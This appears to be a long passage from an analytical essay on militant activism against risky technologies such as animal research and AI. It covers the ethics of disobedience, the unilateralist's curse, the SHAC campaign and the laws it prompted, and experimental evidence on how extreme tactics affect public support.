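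Kaufmyn met the first three conditions. Lovejoy met two of them, and whether he met the third depends on whether destroying an unoccupied tower counts as violence. But dangerous technology is a poor fit for Rawls's idea of a clear injustice. Anyone can see that a law bars a minority from voting, but the chance of a reactor accident depends on estimates that experts dispute, so the protester is asking the majority to accept a forecast as well as a principle. One answer is that it is unjust to impose a grave risk on people who never agreed to it, including children. This is more convincing if the people imposing the risk admit that it exists, as several heads of AI companies have.

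The philosopher Candice Delmas thinks Rawls's conditions are too narrow. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she argues that covert, evasive or forceful disobedience can also be justified, and is sometimes a duty. People who helped slaves escape in the United States had to work in secret, and giving themselves up would have betrayed the people they were hiding. She argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in danger, can also be reasons to resist unjust laws. She still requires resisters to respect other people's basic interests, so her argument doesn't justify murder.

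Delmas's view explains leaks better than Rawls's does. Mordechai Vanunu could not have announced in advance that he would photograph the inside of Dimona. Her view is less helpful to people who secretly destroy experiments. An escaped slave was free whether or not the public approved, but wrecking a crop trial rarely ends the danger the saboteurs fear, so they still need to persuade people. Secrecy also makes their mistakes harder to catch, because nobody can question their evidence.

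### The argument from catastrophe

Some people argue that a large enough danger overrides all these rules. If a technology might kill all eight billion people on Earth, a crime with even a one in a million chance of preventing that would save 8,000 lives on average. This reasoning could justify almost any crime.

By the same arithmetic, the crime would kill 8,000 more people on average than it saved if it also had a two in a million chance of causing the catastrophe, perhaps by discrediting the people trying to prevent it. Nobody can estimate such tiny chances well enough to know which is larger. The argument is stronger when the danger is well established and the act would clearly stop it, but then an ordinary necessity defence might also succeed.

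Even someone who has weighed both chances carefully should worry about how many others are making the same judgment. If many people judge independently whether to do something, and any one of them can do it alone, the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to act. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

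Suppose that destroying a laboratory would be wrong, and that ten activists each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking it justified. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one acts. With 100 such activists, it is almost certain that at least one will. To reduce the risk for the group of ten to 10 per cent, each activist would need to be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time.

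Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others think, even if they feel sure themselves. If an activist acted only when at least one of the other nine agreed, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall from 65 to 26 per cent. If six of the ten had to agree, it would fall to about one in 6,800.

These figures assume that the activists make their mistakes independently, but members of a small group often read the same things and trust the same people. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful attack would be 10 per cent whether or not they consulted each other. An activist would therefore learn more by asking somebody outside the group who shares its fear but not its opinions about tactics.

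Waiting for agreement can also prevent justified action. Suppose the act is justified, but each of the ten has only a 60 per cent chance of seeing this. Six or more of them will agree only about 63 per cent of the time, so the group will fail to act in more than a third of such cases. Failing to act matters most when there is only one chance to prevent a disaster.

The unilateralist's curse is a much stronger argument against acts that can't be reversed. If Stop AI was wrong to chain OpenAI's doors, the mistake wasted a chain and some police time. Nobody can undo a killing or make a leaked secret private again, so a person considering killing or leaking has far more reason to ask what everyone else with the same evidence has decided. Activists can fairly point out that the curse applies to companies as well. If ten laboratories could each release a dangerous AI system, the one that most underestimates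 the danger is the most likely to release it.

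## How governments and institutions responded

When a campaigner acts alone, the rest of the movement has to deal with the consequences. The targeted industry asks the government for help, ministers widen the criminal law, and the police start watching the whole movement. People who have only ever handed out leaflets may then get a visit from the police, or find that a new offence could cover their next demonstration. All of this happened in Britain after Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) set out to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company.

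### The case for new offences

Drug companies had influence with ministers because they could invest abroad instead. Nasser reports that GlaxoSmithKline and AstraZeneca threatened to withhold new investment from Britain, and that the Japanese companies on SHAC's list also lobbied the government. The drug companies' trade association counted 177 instances of damage in 2004, almost three times as many as in 2002, according to CMS Law-Now's *New protection for businesses from animal rights extremists* (2005).

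The police also had difficulty using the law against protesters. Protesters in Lancashire spread their visits across many employees, which Nasser took as a sign that they knew the law on harassment. If thirty people each send an employee one abusive letter, the employee suffers repeated abuse, but each sender has written only once. Officers at demonstrations outside people's homes often left because they saw no offence they could act on immediately.

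Sally Dillenback ran the Dallas office of an insurance broker that served Huntingdon. In 2002 she found the names of her children and their school on the website of SHAC's American branch. Someone in her position could reasonably argue that the police should be able to intervene before anyone throws a firebomb.

### What the laws made criminal

| Law | What it made a crime | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
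| **UK, 2005** | Using crimes, or civil wrongs that cause loss, to make firms drop an animal research organisation; threatening people connected with one | 5 years |
| **US, 2006** | Damaging the property of an animal business or its partners, or making people fear death or serious injury, in order to disrupt the business | 1 year for minor cases, life if somebody dies |
| **Idaho, 2014** | Lying to get into a farm, or filming its operations without consent | 1 year |
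| **France, 2015** | Entering a civil nuclear site without permission | 1 year, more with aggravating circumstances |
| **England and Wales, 2026** | Interfering with the operation of drug or animal research sites | 1 year |

The British offences, in the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005*, were aimed at secondary and tertiary targeting, and they protect even a friend of someone who works for a supplier's supplier. Persuading a firm to break a contract is not in itself an offence, and the Act exempts trade disputes.

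The lawyer Benjamin Newton objected that the Act turned minor offences, and some acts that were not crimes at all, into serious offences (Newton, in *Off balance*). For example, campaigners might sit down in a supplier's lobby, costing it a day's business, and refuse to leave until it drops a customer that makes missiles. They would probably be charged with aggravated trespass, which carries up to three months in prison. They would risk five years if the customer instead tested drugs on animals.

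Lawful groups, including the civil liberties organisation Liberty, sent briefings on the bill to the House of Lords. Animal Aid (2005) reported that parliament then amended the bill significantly to protect peaceful protest. Moderates therefore had to spend time limiting a law that other people's attacks had prompted.

In the United States, a 1992 law protected laboratories and farms, but by the early 2000s animal rights activists were also attacking banks and insurers that owned no animals. The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006 extended protection to those firms, while exempting peaceful picketing. In a law review article, Grubbs calls the activists' goals laudable but argues that their worst methods deserve the name terrorism. But the Act also applies to damage that frightens nobody, and in 2017 a federal appeals court upheld its use against two men who had released mink from a fur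 farm.

Prosecutors won convictions of SHAC's American organisers under the older law. In *United States of America v. Darius Fullmer* (2009), the Third Circuit upheld the convictions of the American branch and six individuals. The defendants had used their website to publish home addresses, praise break-ins and vandalism, and coordinate online attacks that crashed Huntingdon's computers twice, at a cost of $465,000. They had also posted disclaimers that anonymous activists unconnected with SHAC did everything illegal. The court ruled that the law was constitutional and that there was enough evidence of a conspiracy.

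The ruling is easier to defend for some defendants than for others. The online attacks were illegal, and the organisers had told supporters that taking part in one was "mandatory". But Joshua Harper, according to FindLaw, had only advocated and praised what others did, and his conviction especially troubled the dissenting judge. If praise can help prove a conspiracy, lawful campaigners have to be careful about applauding crimes.

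A later prosecution in California failed. Prosecutors charged four people under the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act over protests at researchers' homes. The judge rejected a constitutional challenge in October 2009, as Georgetown Law noted, but dismissed the charges the following year because prosecutors had not specified what the four had done.

State laws against filming on farms applied even to activists who had damaged nothing. In 2003 the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings state legislators and companies together, drafted a model bill on "ecological terrorism" that also covered some filming inside animal facilities. Idaho passed its law after an undercover film showed workers beating cows at a dairy. In Idaho, a person could then get a year in jail for making such a film but at most six months for a first offence of animal cruelty.

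Federal courts have struck down all or part of the laws against undercover investigations of farms in several states, including Utah, Kansas and North Carolina. In 2018 an appeals court struck down Idaho's bans on filming and on lying to enter a farm, but let the state punish people who lied to get a job there if they meant to harm the business. In 2024 an appeals court upheld a narrower law in Iowa. Infiltrators in the United States therefore have a fairly strong right to film what they see, but a much weaker right to lie to get in.

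In 2015 the French parliament created a specific offence for intruding on nuclear sites, in response to Greenpeace. Courts had given the group's earlier intruders suspended sentences under ordinary law. Greenpeace activists still entered the Cattenom and Cruas-Meysse nuclear plants in 2017. A court sentenced two of the Cattenom activists to two months in prison, but an appeal court later replaced the prison terms with fines.

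### Policing and peaceful protest

Police in Lancashire tried to make SHAC's supporters feel watched. Officers greeted protesters by their first names and visited them at home, partly to make them suspicious of one another. They also followed some activists but saw no crimes. They used laws on unlicensed collecting, street trading and vagrancy to cut off SHAC's money. These tactics may have helped to protect employees, but police used them on whoever turned up to protest, including people who had never threatened anyone.

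Government pressure continued after the campaign had faded. Ellefsen and Busher report that armed counter-terrorism police raided British activists in 2012, and that the prosecutions that followed were for minor incidents such as spray-painted slogans.

In February 2026, more than 11 years after SHAC closed, the British government added life sciences to the "key national infrastructure" covered by the Public Order Act 2023. The Act makes it an offence to prevent such a site from being used to any extent. Blocking a van carrying beagles could therefore be an offence, but standing beside the road with a placard shouldn't be. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told a parliamentary committee that protests were threatening the country's ability to make vaccines and that some companies could not function properly (Hansard's *Draft Public Order Act 2023* (2025)).

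MPs from several parties replied that harassment, criminal damage and blocking the road were already crimes. One of them, Kerry McCarthy, doubted that the country would grind to a halt if a breeder occasionally could not deliver its beagles. Her argument is more persuasive for a breeder than for a vaccine factory, and the regulations cover both. The High Court has since allowed the charity Animal Aid to challenge the regulations, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court Grants Permission for Judicial Review Challenge to Public Order Regulations*.

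### Did the laws reduce attacks?

Attacks in Britain fell soon after the 2005 offences came into force that July. Houlton reported in the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive in 2006 that there were 15 attacks on private homes in the first half of that year, less than half as many as in the same months of 2005.

But incidents in Lancashire had already fallen by 83 per cent by March 2005, before the new offences applied. The companies there relied on injunctions, guards and a dedicated police team. Prosecutors also used a much older offence, blackmail, to get SHAC's founders jailed. The new offences probably helped, but the police and the companies could do a great deal without them.

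A short lull isn't strong evidence that tougher laws worked. Soon after the September 2001 attacks, scientists told a House of Lords committee that extremists had eased off, partly because of an earlier round of tougher laws, Times Higher Education reported. Damage then rose to its 2004 level. Attacks on homes became rarer after 2005, but the drug industry still counted nine incidents involving incendiary devices between 2005 and 2007.

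In the most careful test, *Counterterrorism and Radical Eco-Groups* (Carson, 2014) used a list of 1,068 illegal acts by radical environmental and animal rights activists to estimate the effects of four US federal laws. The method, series hazard modelling, is based on the time between incidents. If a law deters people, that time should get longer.

After AETA, the daily risk of an incident was 47 per cent lower overall and 52 per cent lower for incidents motivated only by animal rights. If incidents had occurred every 14 days on average, a 47 per cent cut would lengthen the gap to about 26 days. Neither the 1992 law nor a general anti-terrorism law of 1996 had a significant effect.

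Carson also found signs that activists had switched targets or methods. In 1988 Congress made it a federal crime to drive metal spikes into trees to stop loggers. Afterwards, incidents motivated only by the environment became 15 per cent less likely, but animal rights incidents and incidents that caused damage became more likely. Some activists may have changed causes, or the animal rights movement may just have been growing.

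The AETA result is much less impressive next to the yearly totals in Carson's doctoral thesis, *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* (2010), which fell from 159 incidents in 2001 to 28 in 2006, then rose to 29 in 2007. President Bush signed AETA in late November 2006, so nearly all of the decline came before the law. The model may still show an effect because it adjusts for a long upward trend since 1970, and so predicts many more incidents for 2007 than occurred in 2006. The data also end 13 months after the law. The arrests of a prolific Earth Liberation Front cell, which began in December 2005, probably explain part of the low numbers.

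The thesis also counted incidents by month and by quarter. These counts rose after the 1988 and 1992 laws, which looks like backlash, whereas the time between incidents suggested deterrence. Both methods are reasonable, but they disagree about the direction of the effect in the same data, so neither conclusion is reliable.

Carson also interviewed 25 activists, many of whom said they worried about how a criminal record would affect their future. One was never likely to burn down a laboratory, but avoided even protests that might lead to arrest because an arrest could ruin their chance of going to medical school.

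### Hiding names and places

Britain also made shareholders and directors harder to find. A 2006 law let companies refuse to show their list of shareholders to anyone without a proper purpose, and directors could later keep their home addresses off the public register. These changes protected people from campaigners visiting their homes at night, but they also made lawful research into companies harder, including companies that had nothing to do with animals.

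Official secrecy continued after the attacks that justified it had stopped. In 2022 a campaigner, Deborah Cox, asked the Home Office which public bodies held licences for animal research. The Home Office refused on safety grounds, and its examples of the danger included a bomb attack 34 years earlier and the theft of the body from the Staffordshire grave.

In *Deborah Cox v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2024), the First-tier Tribunal ordered the Home Office to release the list of 82 bodies, because the department had not shown that naming them would endanger anyone. By then, 61 of them had identified themselves to Cox. The Home Office did have more recent evidence of intimidation. Staff at some sites had received funeral plans in the post, and police had made 43 arrests in a year. But the judges understood that most, if not all, of those arrests concerned one private company.

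Other information remains secret. In February 2026 the information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office need not even say whether it held audit reports on a named site. The government also refused to tell a campaign group why it was again licensing tests connected with cosmetics, under a 1986 law that forbids officials to disclose what researchers tell them in confidence. In August the Upper Tribunal held in *Cruelty Free International v 1) Information Commissioner 2) Home Office* (2026) that this refusal violated the group's right to receive information, but the judges had no power to override the law.

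The group celebrated the ruling with the headline *Upper Tribunal says secrecy around UK animal experiments is unlawful*, but it still didn't get the documents. The law at issue is older than SHAC, so attacks in the 2000s can't have caused all this secrecy.

### Scientists start to speak

While ministries and companies were hiding names, some supporters of animal research demonstrated publicly. In January 2006 Laurie Pycroft, a 16-year-old, founded Pro-Test to defend the laboratory Oxford was building. Several hundred people joined its first march through the city that February, and well-known scientists publicly defended work that many of their colleagues had kept quiet about. In May Tony Blair, the prime minister, signed a petition supporting medical research on animals.

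Pro-Test organised marches in response to the attacks. Students could march against firebombing without having a settled view on every experiment. The marches also made it safer for researchers to speak, because activists would find it harder to single out one scientist among hundreds.

Institutions took longer to respond. In May 2014, 72 organisations signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, organised by Understanding Animal Research. They promised to be clear about when, how and why they used animals, to give the media and the public more information, to create opportunities for people to find out about the work, and to report on their progress every year. The Concordat is voluntary, and laboratories that choose what to show will rarely show their worst incidents, but signatories can no longer pretend that they don't use animals.

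Attacks seem to have made British institutions more closed at first and more open later, but the openness did not follow automatically. The Concordat came years after the mass arrests, when signing was much less dangerous. A 2012 poll showing weaker public support had also given laboratories a reason to explain themselves. Universities then opened up faster than the Home Office because they needed the public's goodwill, while an official who released a name risked being blamed for any attack that followed.

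### AI companies and governments in 2026

AI companies were tightening security before anyone attacked Sam Altman's home. In 2025 OpenAI restricted access to its most sensitive work and introduced fingerprint checks for some rooms, mainly because it feared theft and spying. During the lockdown that November, it told employees to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with its logo. After the firebombing, executives at several companies reviewed their own protection. In September 2026 reporters revealed that Anthropic planned a system to track anti-AI activists.

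Company surveillance can harm peaceful critics more than guards do, especially if the critics never learn of it. A company that has received death threats has good reason to read what people post about it, but it would be easier to trust if it published rules on whom it tracks, how long it keeps the records and when it passes them to the police.

Protection is also uneven, because few councillors can afford a security team. That April, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

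Altman wrote that people's fear of AI was justified, asked for policies to help with the economic disruption, and urged everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He did not call for new limits on protest. His request to de-escalate is reasonable after a firebombing, but it groups harsh words with violence, which is how lawful critics of animal research came under suspicion.

Governments have mostly relied on ordinary criminal law. Stop AI's blockaders faced charges such as trespass. Federal prosecutors said they might treat the Altman case as domestic terrorism, but only for the accused man. Public accounts of the case describe no use of extremism powers against PauseAI or Stop AI.

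Governments do have wider powers. In September 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to investigate the networks and funders behind political violence, and under that order an organisation could be investigated because of what one member did. In Britain, ministers can extend the 2005 offences to protect any kind of organisation that suffers a similar series of attacks, without a new Act. Parliament created those offences more than five years after SHAC began, so it is too soon after the attack on Altman's home to rule out new laws.

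## What such tactics do to public support

Politicians find it easier to restrict a movement that most people dislike. Critics of sabotage often warn that it turns the public against a cause, while its defenders say it makes moderates look reasonable. Both can be right, because support for a cause is different from support for its moderates.

Such tactics can move support for the activists, for more moderate groups, for the cause and for a particular policy in different directions, so a poll on one of these is little evidence about the others. Someone who reads that activists smashed an AI company's windows may think less of those activists but better of a group that only holds marches. The same reader may become more or less worried about AI, and may or may not want a law that requires safety tests.

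### Support for the activists themselves

Researchers agree most about how extreme tactics affect public support for the group that uses them. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on protests that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020). Participants learned about either a moderate or an extreme protest, then answered questions about the movement. The causes ranged from Black Lives Matter to opposition to abortion.

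In one of the experiments, some participants read about activists who broke into an animal testing facility and set the animals loose, and others read about activists who marched peacefully outside. Washington Examiner's *The Activist's Dilemma* reports that the break-in won less support. But Faunalytics' *The Challenges Of Researching Animal Advocacy Protests* points out that the experiment lacked a comparison group that read about no protest, so the break-in may have reduced support for the movement, or the march may have increased it.

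In all six experiments, support for the movement was lower after the extreme protest. In five of them, participants also supported the central cause less. Participants' politics made little difference. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic. People who read about extreme protests against Donald Trump became more willing to support him.

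Feinberg and colleagues think support drops in steps. People judge the act immoral, so they feel less connected to the activists, stop seeing them as people like themselves, and withdraw their support. The evidence for these steps is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself. The researchers randomly assigned people to read about different protests, but they could only measure moral judgments and feelings of connection. People who had already turned against the activists might have called them immoral to justify doing so.

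Activists don't seem to expect extreme tactics to reduce public support. In a pilot study of 121 of them, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they generally thought it would increase support. They were probably wrong, but that mistake matters less to someone trying to frighten a supplier.

The choice of target may matter too. *The Target of a Protest* reports an experiment in which 367 people in Britain read a mock BBC article about a climate protest aimed at either a fossil fuel company or a shopping centre. Participants supported the movement less when the target was the shopping centre, and they judged extreme protests there especially harshly. But a 2025 study by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, which used similar targets, found no such difference, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Neither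 study tested anything like a night-time visit to the home of a supplier's employee, whom most people would presumably consider even less deserving of being targeted than shoppers.

Milder disruption may do no damage. *The vegan dilemma* compared disruptive vegan protests with non-disruptive ones. In the first experiment, with 449 people, disruption worsened attitudes to vegans only among women. In the second, with 934 students, disruption had no such effect, but whether the protest was about veganism or fast fashion did make a difference. Some protesters may therefore be unpopular because of their cause, whatever tactics they use.

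### Whether moderates gain

The best-known evidence that extreme tactics can help moderates comes from Simpson and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind *The activist's dilemma*. They ran two experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about one group, whose demands and tactics could be moderate or radical. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

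In the animal rights experiment, the radical version of the first group blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Average support for the second group was 5.25 when the first used these tactics and 5.01 when it marched peacefully. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the first group damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Average support for the second group was 73.15 when the first used these tactics and 69.31 when it did not.

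These gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary. A randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive of the moderates than a randomly chosen person from the other condition about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

The radicals also lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the first group by 0.95 points and raised support for the second group by 0.24. Radical demands reduced the first group's support even more. It was 1.93 points lower when the group wanted to end all use of animals for food than when it wanted better farms and less meat. Those demands had no measurable effect on support for the moderates, so the moderates' gain seems to come from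 the radicals' tactics rather than their demands.

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) found larger effects in *The Radical Flank*, but the effects differed between experiments. In the first experiment, 485 people in Britain read about campaigners who wanted greener food at a university. Support for a peaceful group was higher when the article also described a second group that harassed people who ignored its petition and injured a guard. The gain was 0.50 standard deviations, which means that a random person from that condition would be more supportive than a random person from the comparison condition about 64 per cent of the time. Being compared with the peaceful group did not significantly reduce support for the violent group.

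In the second experiment, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking in Utah. This time the peaceful group's gain of 0.16 was too small to rule out chance. But support for the violent group, which had vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed property at a fracking site, was 0.54 standard deviations lower when it appeared beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one.

Dasch and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. The American article said that the two groups had once been a single organisation and had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared history. Readers may give moderates less credit for being peaceful if they know that the moderates and radicals once belonged to the same organisation. Nearly all the British participants were also sympathetic to environmental causes before they read the article, and in the American experiment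 the moderates did gain support among sympathisers. So the benefit may come mostly from people who already sympathise with the cause.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a much larger experiment, with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants learned about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control condition. The extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. If the five conditions were about equal in size, each had about 1,600 people, enough to detect a gain of 0.14 almost every time, so chance is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

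The design of the smaller experiments gives a better reason for doubt. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast more likely. Someone who hears about an arson attack in March and a petition in May may remember only that "those people" are dangerous. Nobody in the experiments tried to blur the distinction between the groups, either. In real disputes, companies and politicians have good reason to treat moderates and militants as one movement, which moderates have good reason to dispute. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home at once, which these researchers would expect to protect them.

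### Worry about the problem, and support for a policy

Findings differ most on support for the cause itself. The French participants who learned about extreme protests became less willing to join the climate movement. Their support for climate policies, including a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, also fell, and it fell more when the protests were more extreme.

Nylund's team found nearly the opposite. They compared a peaceful rally with a protest in which activists blockaded and spray-painted a building, first among 178 Australian psychology students and then among 511 people in Britain. The extreme protest reduced support for the activists in both experiments. In the British experiment, which measured more outcomes, it also made people more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it.

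Nylund suggests that climate change is so widely recognised as urgent that people keep caring about it even when they dislike the protesters. This could explain why the result differs from those of Feinberg and colleagues, but not why it differs from the French result, which was also about climate change.

| | The group using extreme tactics | Its moderates | The cause or its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
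| **Feinberg and colleagues** | Lost support | Not tested | Lost support in five of six experiments |
| **Simpson and colleagues** | Lost support | Small gain | No change |
| **Dasch and colleagues** | Lost support in one of two experiments | Gain in one of two experiments | No change in views of the overall movement |
| ***Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*** | Lost support | No change | Lost support |
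| **Nylund's team** | Lost support | Not tested | Concern rose |

Participants in Nylund's study and the French experiment answered different questions. People can worry about a problem and still oppose a tax, and some may oppose one partly because they don't want to reward the activists. The protests also differed, since spray paint washes off and a wrecked railway signal can strand thousands of people. Nylund's team compared extreme protest only with moderate protest, whereas the French experiment also had a control condition. If a quiet rally makes people less worried, perhaps because it makes the problem look manageable, people could be more worried after extreme protest than after the rally, yet no more worried than if they had seen no protest.

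The French result is the more worrying of the two for a campaign to restrict a technology, because such a campaign needs people to accept a particular rule that they may have to pay for.

### Attention

James Ozden, who founded the research group Social Change Lab after working for protest groups, has a good objection to most of these experiments, which guarantee that every participant hears about the protest. In real life, a peaceful march may get two paragraphs in a local paper while a blocked motorway leads the national news. In his notes on *Feinberg et al., 2020*, Ozden argues that an extreme protest can achieve less per viewer but more in total.

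Ozden's objection works only if extreme protest wins more support than no protest at all. Suppose a march wins over 3 per cent of the 100,000 people who hear about it, and a blockade wins over only 1 per cent of five million. The march gains 3,000 supporters and the blockade gains 50,000, so Ozden is right. But if the blockade instead puts off 1 per cent of the people who hear about it, it loses 50,000 supporters, and the publicity has made things worse. An experiment that compares two kinds of protest can't show whether extreme protest is better than none. The French experiment could, and its result was discouraging.

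Publicity can still put a neglected subject on the agenda. In September 2021, the group Insulate Britain began blocking roads to demand home insulation. Energy Monitor reported that mentions of insulation in British newspapers doubled over the following months. The increase in coverage doesn't show that readers wanted the government to pay for insulation.

Social Change Lab also surveyed 1,415 people before and after a real protest, in which the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent within two weeks. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

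This is some of the best evidence from outside an experiment that moderate groups gain support, because the participants were not given two descriptions to compare. But everyone in Britain could have heard about the motorway protest, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. A United Nations climate conference also opened in Egypt the same week. Someone who started following climate news because of the conference might have learned about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth without the first causing the second.

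Disruptive climate protests don't seem to reduce concern about climate change or support for climate policy, according to research by Oscar Berglund and Colin Davis summarised in *How Effective are Climate Protests at Swaying Policy* (American University's CECE, 2023). Most of these protests caused delays, mess and annoyance, so the public may not react as calmly to arson.

Any backlash may also fade. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that disruptive animal rights protests can worsen attitudes to animals in the short term, but that other research by the group suggests the damage doesn't last. Whether it lasts probably depends on how memorable the act was. For example, strangers were still bringing up the theft of a body from a Staffordshire grave years afterwards.

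Feinberg's team suggests that a little-known movement might start with extreme acts and become moderate once people have heard of it. *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* reports this as advice to activists, but the six experiments didn't test it. A movement that follows the advice is assuming that people will remember the issue but forget the extreme acts that drew their attention to it.

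### Votes, donations and armed campaigns

Elections and donations are better evidence than what people tell researchers, because they show what people do. They are harder to interpret, because riots don't occur at random, and whatever led to a riot may also have affected votes or donations.

The sociologist Herbert Haines studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. According to an article about Just Stop Oil in Waging Nonviolence (2022), he found that moderate organisations received more money as radical activity grew. The radicals may have frightened donors into funding the moderates instead. But the civil rights cause was gaining ground in those years, which could also explain the increase, and a wealthy foundation may react differently from the average voter.

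The political scientist Omar Wasow studied votes in the same period. Violent protests moved public debate from civil rights towards crime control, and Wasow estimated that they shifted between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters to the Republicans in 1968. The wide range shows how uncertain the estimate is. To separate the effect of riots from other differences between places, Wasow compared areas by rainfall, since rain keeps people indoors whatever their politics.

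Dasch and colleagues review several other studies of real events, and these disagree as well:

- Ben Farrer and Graig Klein found that the Green Party won fewer votes in American elections where environmental sabotage had occurred nearby.
- A riot broke out in Barcelona while pollsters were conducting a survey. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared the answers from before and after, and found that support for the movement against austerity fell by about 12 percentage points.
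- During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, Eric Shuman's team found that conservatives were more supportive of the protesters' policy goals where there had been a mixture of peaceful and violent protests nearby.

The Green Party result is the closest to the cases of wrecked crops and burned laboratories. It suggests that people who had no part in the sabotage can lose support because of it. But saboteurs may choose places with a logging company or a new housing development, where voters could have other reasons to dislike the Greens.

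Other researchers have compared whole campaigns, most of them attempts to bring down a government or drive out an occupier. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that having an armed group fighting for the same cause made no significant difference overall to whether a peaceful mass campaign succeeded. Elizabeth Tompkins found that a radical flank helped a campaign make progress but also made the state more likely to repress the whole campaign, including its moderates. This matches the Huntingdon campaign, where businesses gave way and the police then arrested the organisers.

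These findings apply poorly to disputes over technology. A crowd that fills a capital for a month can make a dictator's soldiers change sides. People who want stricter tests for AI systems or GM crops have no comparable way to force a change, and they live mostly in democracies, where the usual way to get a law passed is to persuade voters. Robb Willer, one of Feinberg's co-authors, also expects the public to be more forgiving of extreme acts against a repressive dictatorship.

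### Opinion about animal research

Martinez-Sanchez and Leech report that 64 per cent of people in the United Kingdom supported the use of animals in medical research in 2014, the year SHAC closed after its 15-year campaign against Huntingdon. A similar share felt uninformed about science. The campaign hadn't persuaded most of the public to reject animal research, but a single figure from its last year can't show whether it had raised or lowered support.

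Martinez-Sanchez and Leech, who lobby for animal research, also write that public support for extremism collapsed. That could have happened even if people's views of animal experiments stayed the same, since a person can detest both firebombs and experiments on monkeys.

In Italian polls, support for experiments on animals for medical research rose from 33 per cent in 2012 to 49 per cent in January 2014. Martinez-Sanchez and Leech credit scientists who had begun to speak up, especially the group Pro-Test Italia. But in April 2013 activists had also occupied an animal facility at the University of Milan and released mice and rabbits, damaging years of research. Some of the rise may have been a reaction against them. The raid and the scientists' advocacy may also have worked together, with the raid drawing public attention to the scientists' case.

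News coverage seems to have little effect on how acceptable people find animal research. In three experiments, Link and colleagues gave 765 Germans a balanced article about animal research and varied one or two details. Including an expert who called the animal experiments unnecessary had a modest effect among 103 students, explaining about 7 per cent of the variation in how acceptable they found the research. It explained 2 per cent and 1 per cent in the two larger experiments. Adding a paragraph about a police investigation into scandalous conditions at a laboratory had no effect.

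Combining details had a larger effect. Readers who saw a critical expert and a picture of an injured dog rated animal research at 2.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.41 for readers who saw a supportive expert and a healthy rat, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. But the researchers compared the two most different of eight versions, and people tend to object more to experiments on dogs than on rats, so the gap isn't all due to the expert and the injuries.

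Some of these researchers worked for institutions that carry out or defend animal experiments, and might welcome a finding that criticism has little effect. The newspaper articles they used also gave equal space to both sides, while PETA's film of the baboon laboratory did not. A weak response to an article with one sad photograph doesn't show that 26 minutes of researchers joking about injured animals would leave viewers unmoved.

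### Leaks, lies and expert opinion

Most of this research measures how people react within minutes to an invented news story. Participants read a whole article that many of them would have skipped at home, and it is written in neutral language, whereas newspapers often judge the events they report. A researcher quoted in Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics* thinks it very likely that hostile wording, particularly in right-wing media, shaped how people saw climate protesters. The experiments also leave out violent repression by the state, which can move sympathy back towards the protesters, according to Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren’t The Same*.

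None of the experiments described here was about AI, and the climate change results may be a poor guide to it, because nearly everyone in Britain already had a view on climate change and many had heard of Friends of the Earth. A moderate group can gain from a contrast with radicals only if people know that it exists. AI safety groups are new and small, so an attack may be the first thing many people hear about anyone who campaigns on the subject. They would then know of no moderate group to compare the attacker with, so spillover seems more likely than contrast.

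The experiments also concentrate on blockades, vandalism and violence. Link's paragraph about a police investigation comes closest to a leak or an undercover film, but it omits how anyone obtained the information. Leakers probably lose less support than vandals, because a leak draws attention to what the target did. A group caught lying probably loses more than either, because people then doubt everything else it says. Greenpeace's trouble after the Brent Spar fits the guess about lying, but nobody seems to have compared these tactics in a single experiment.

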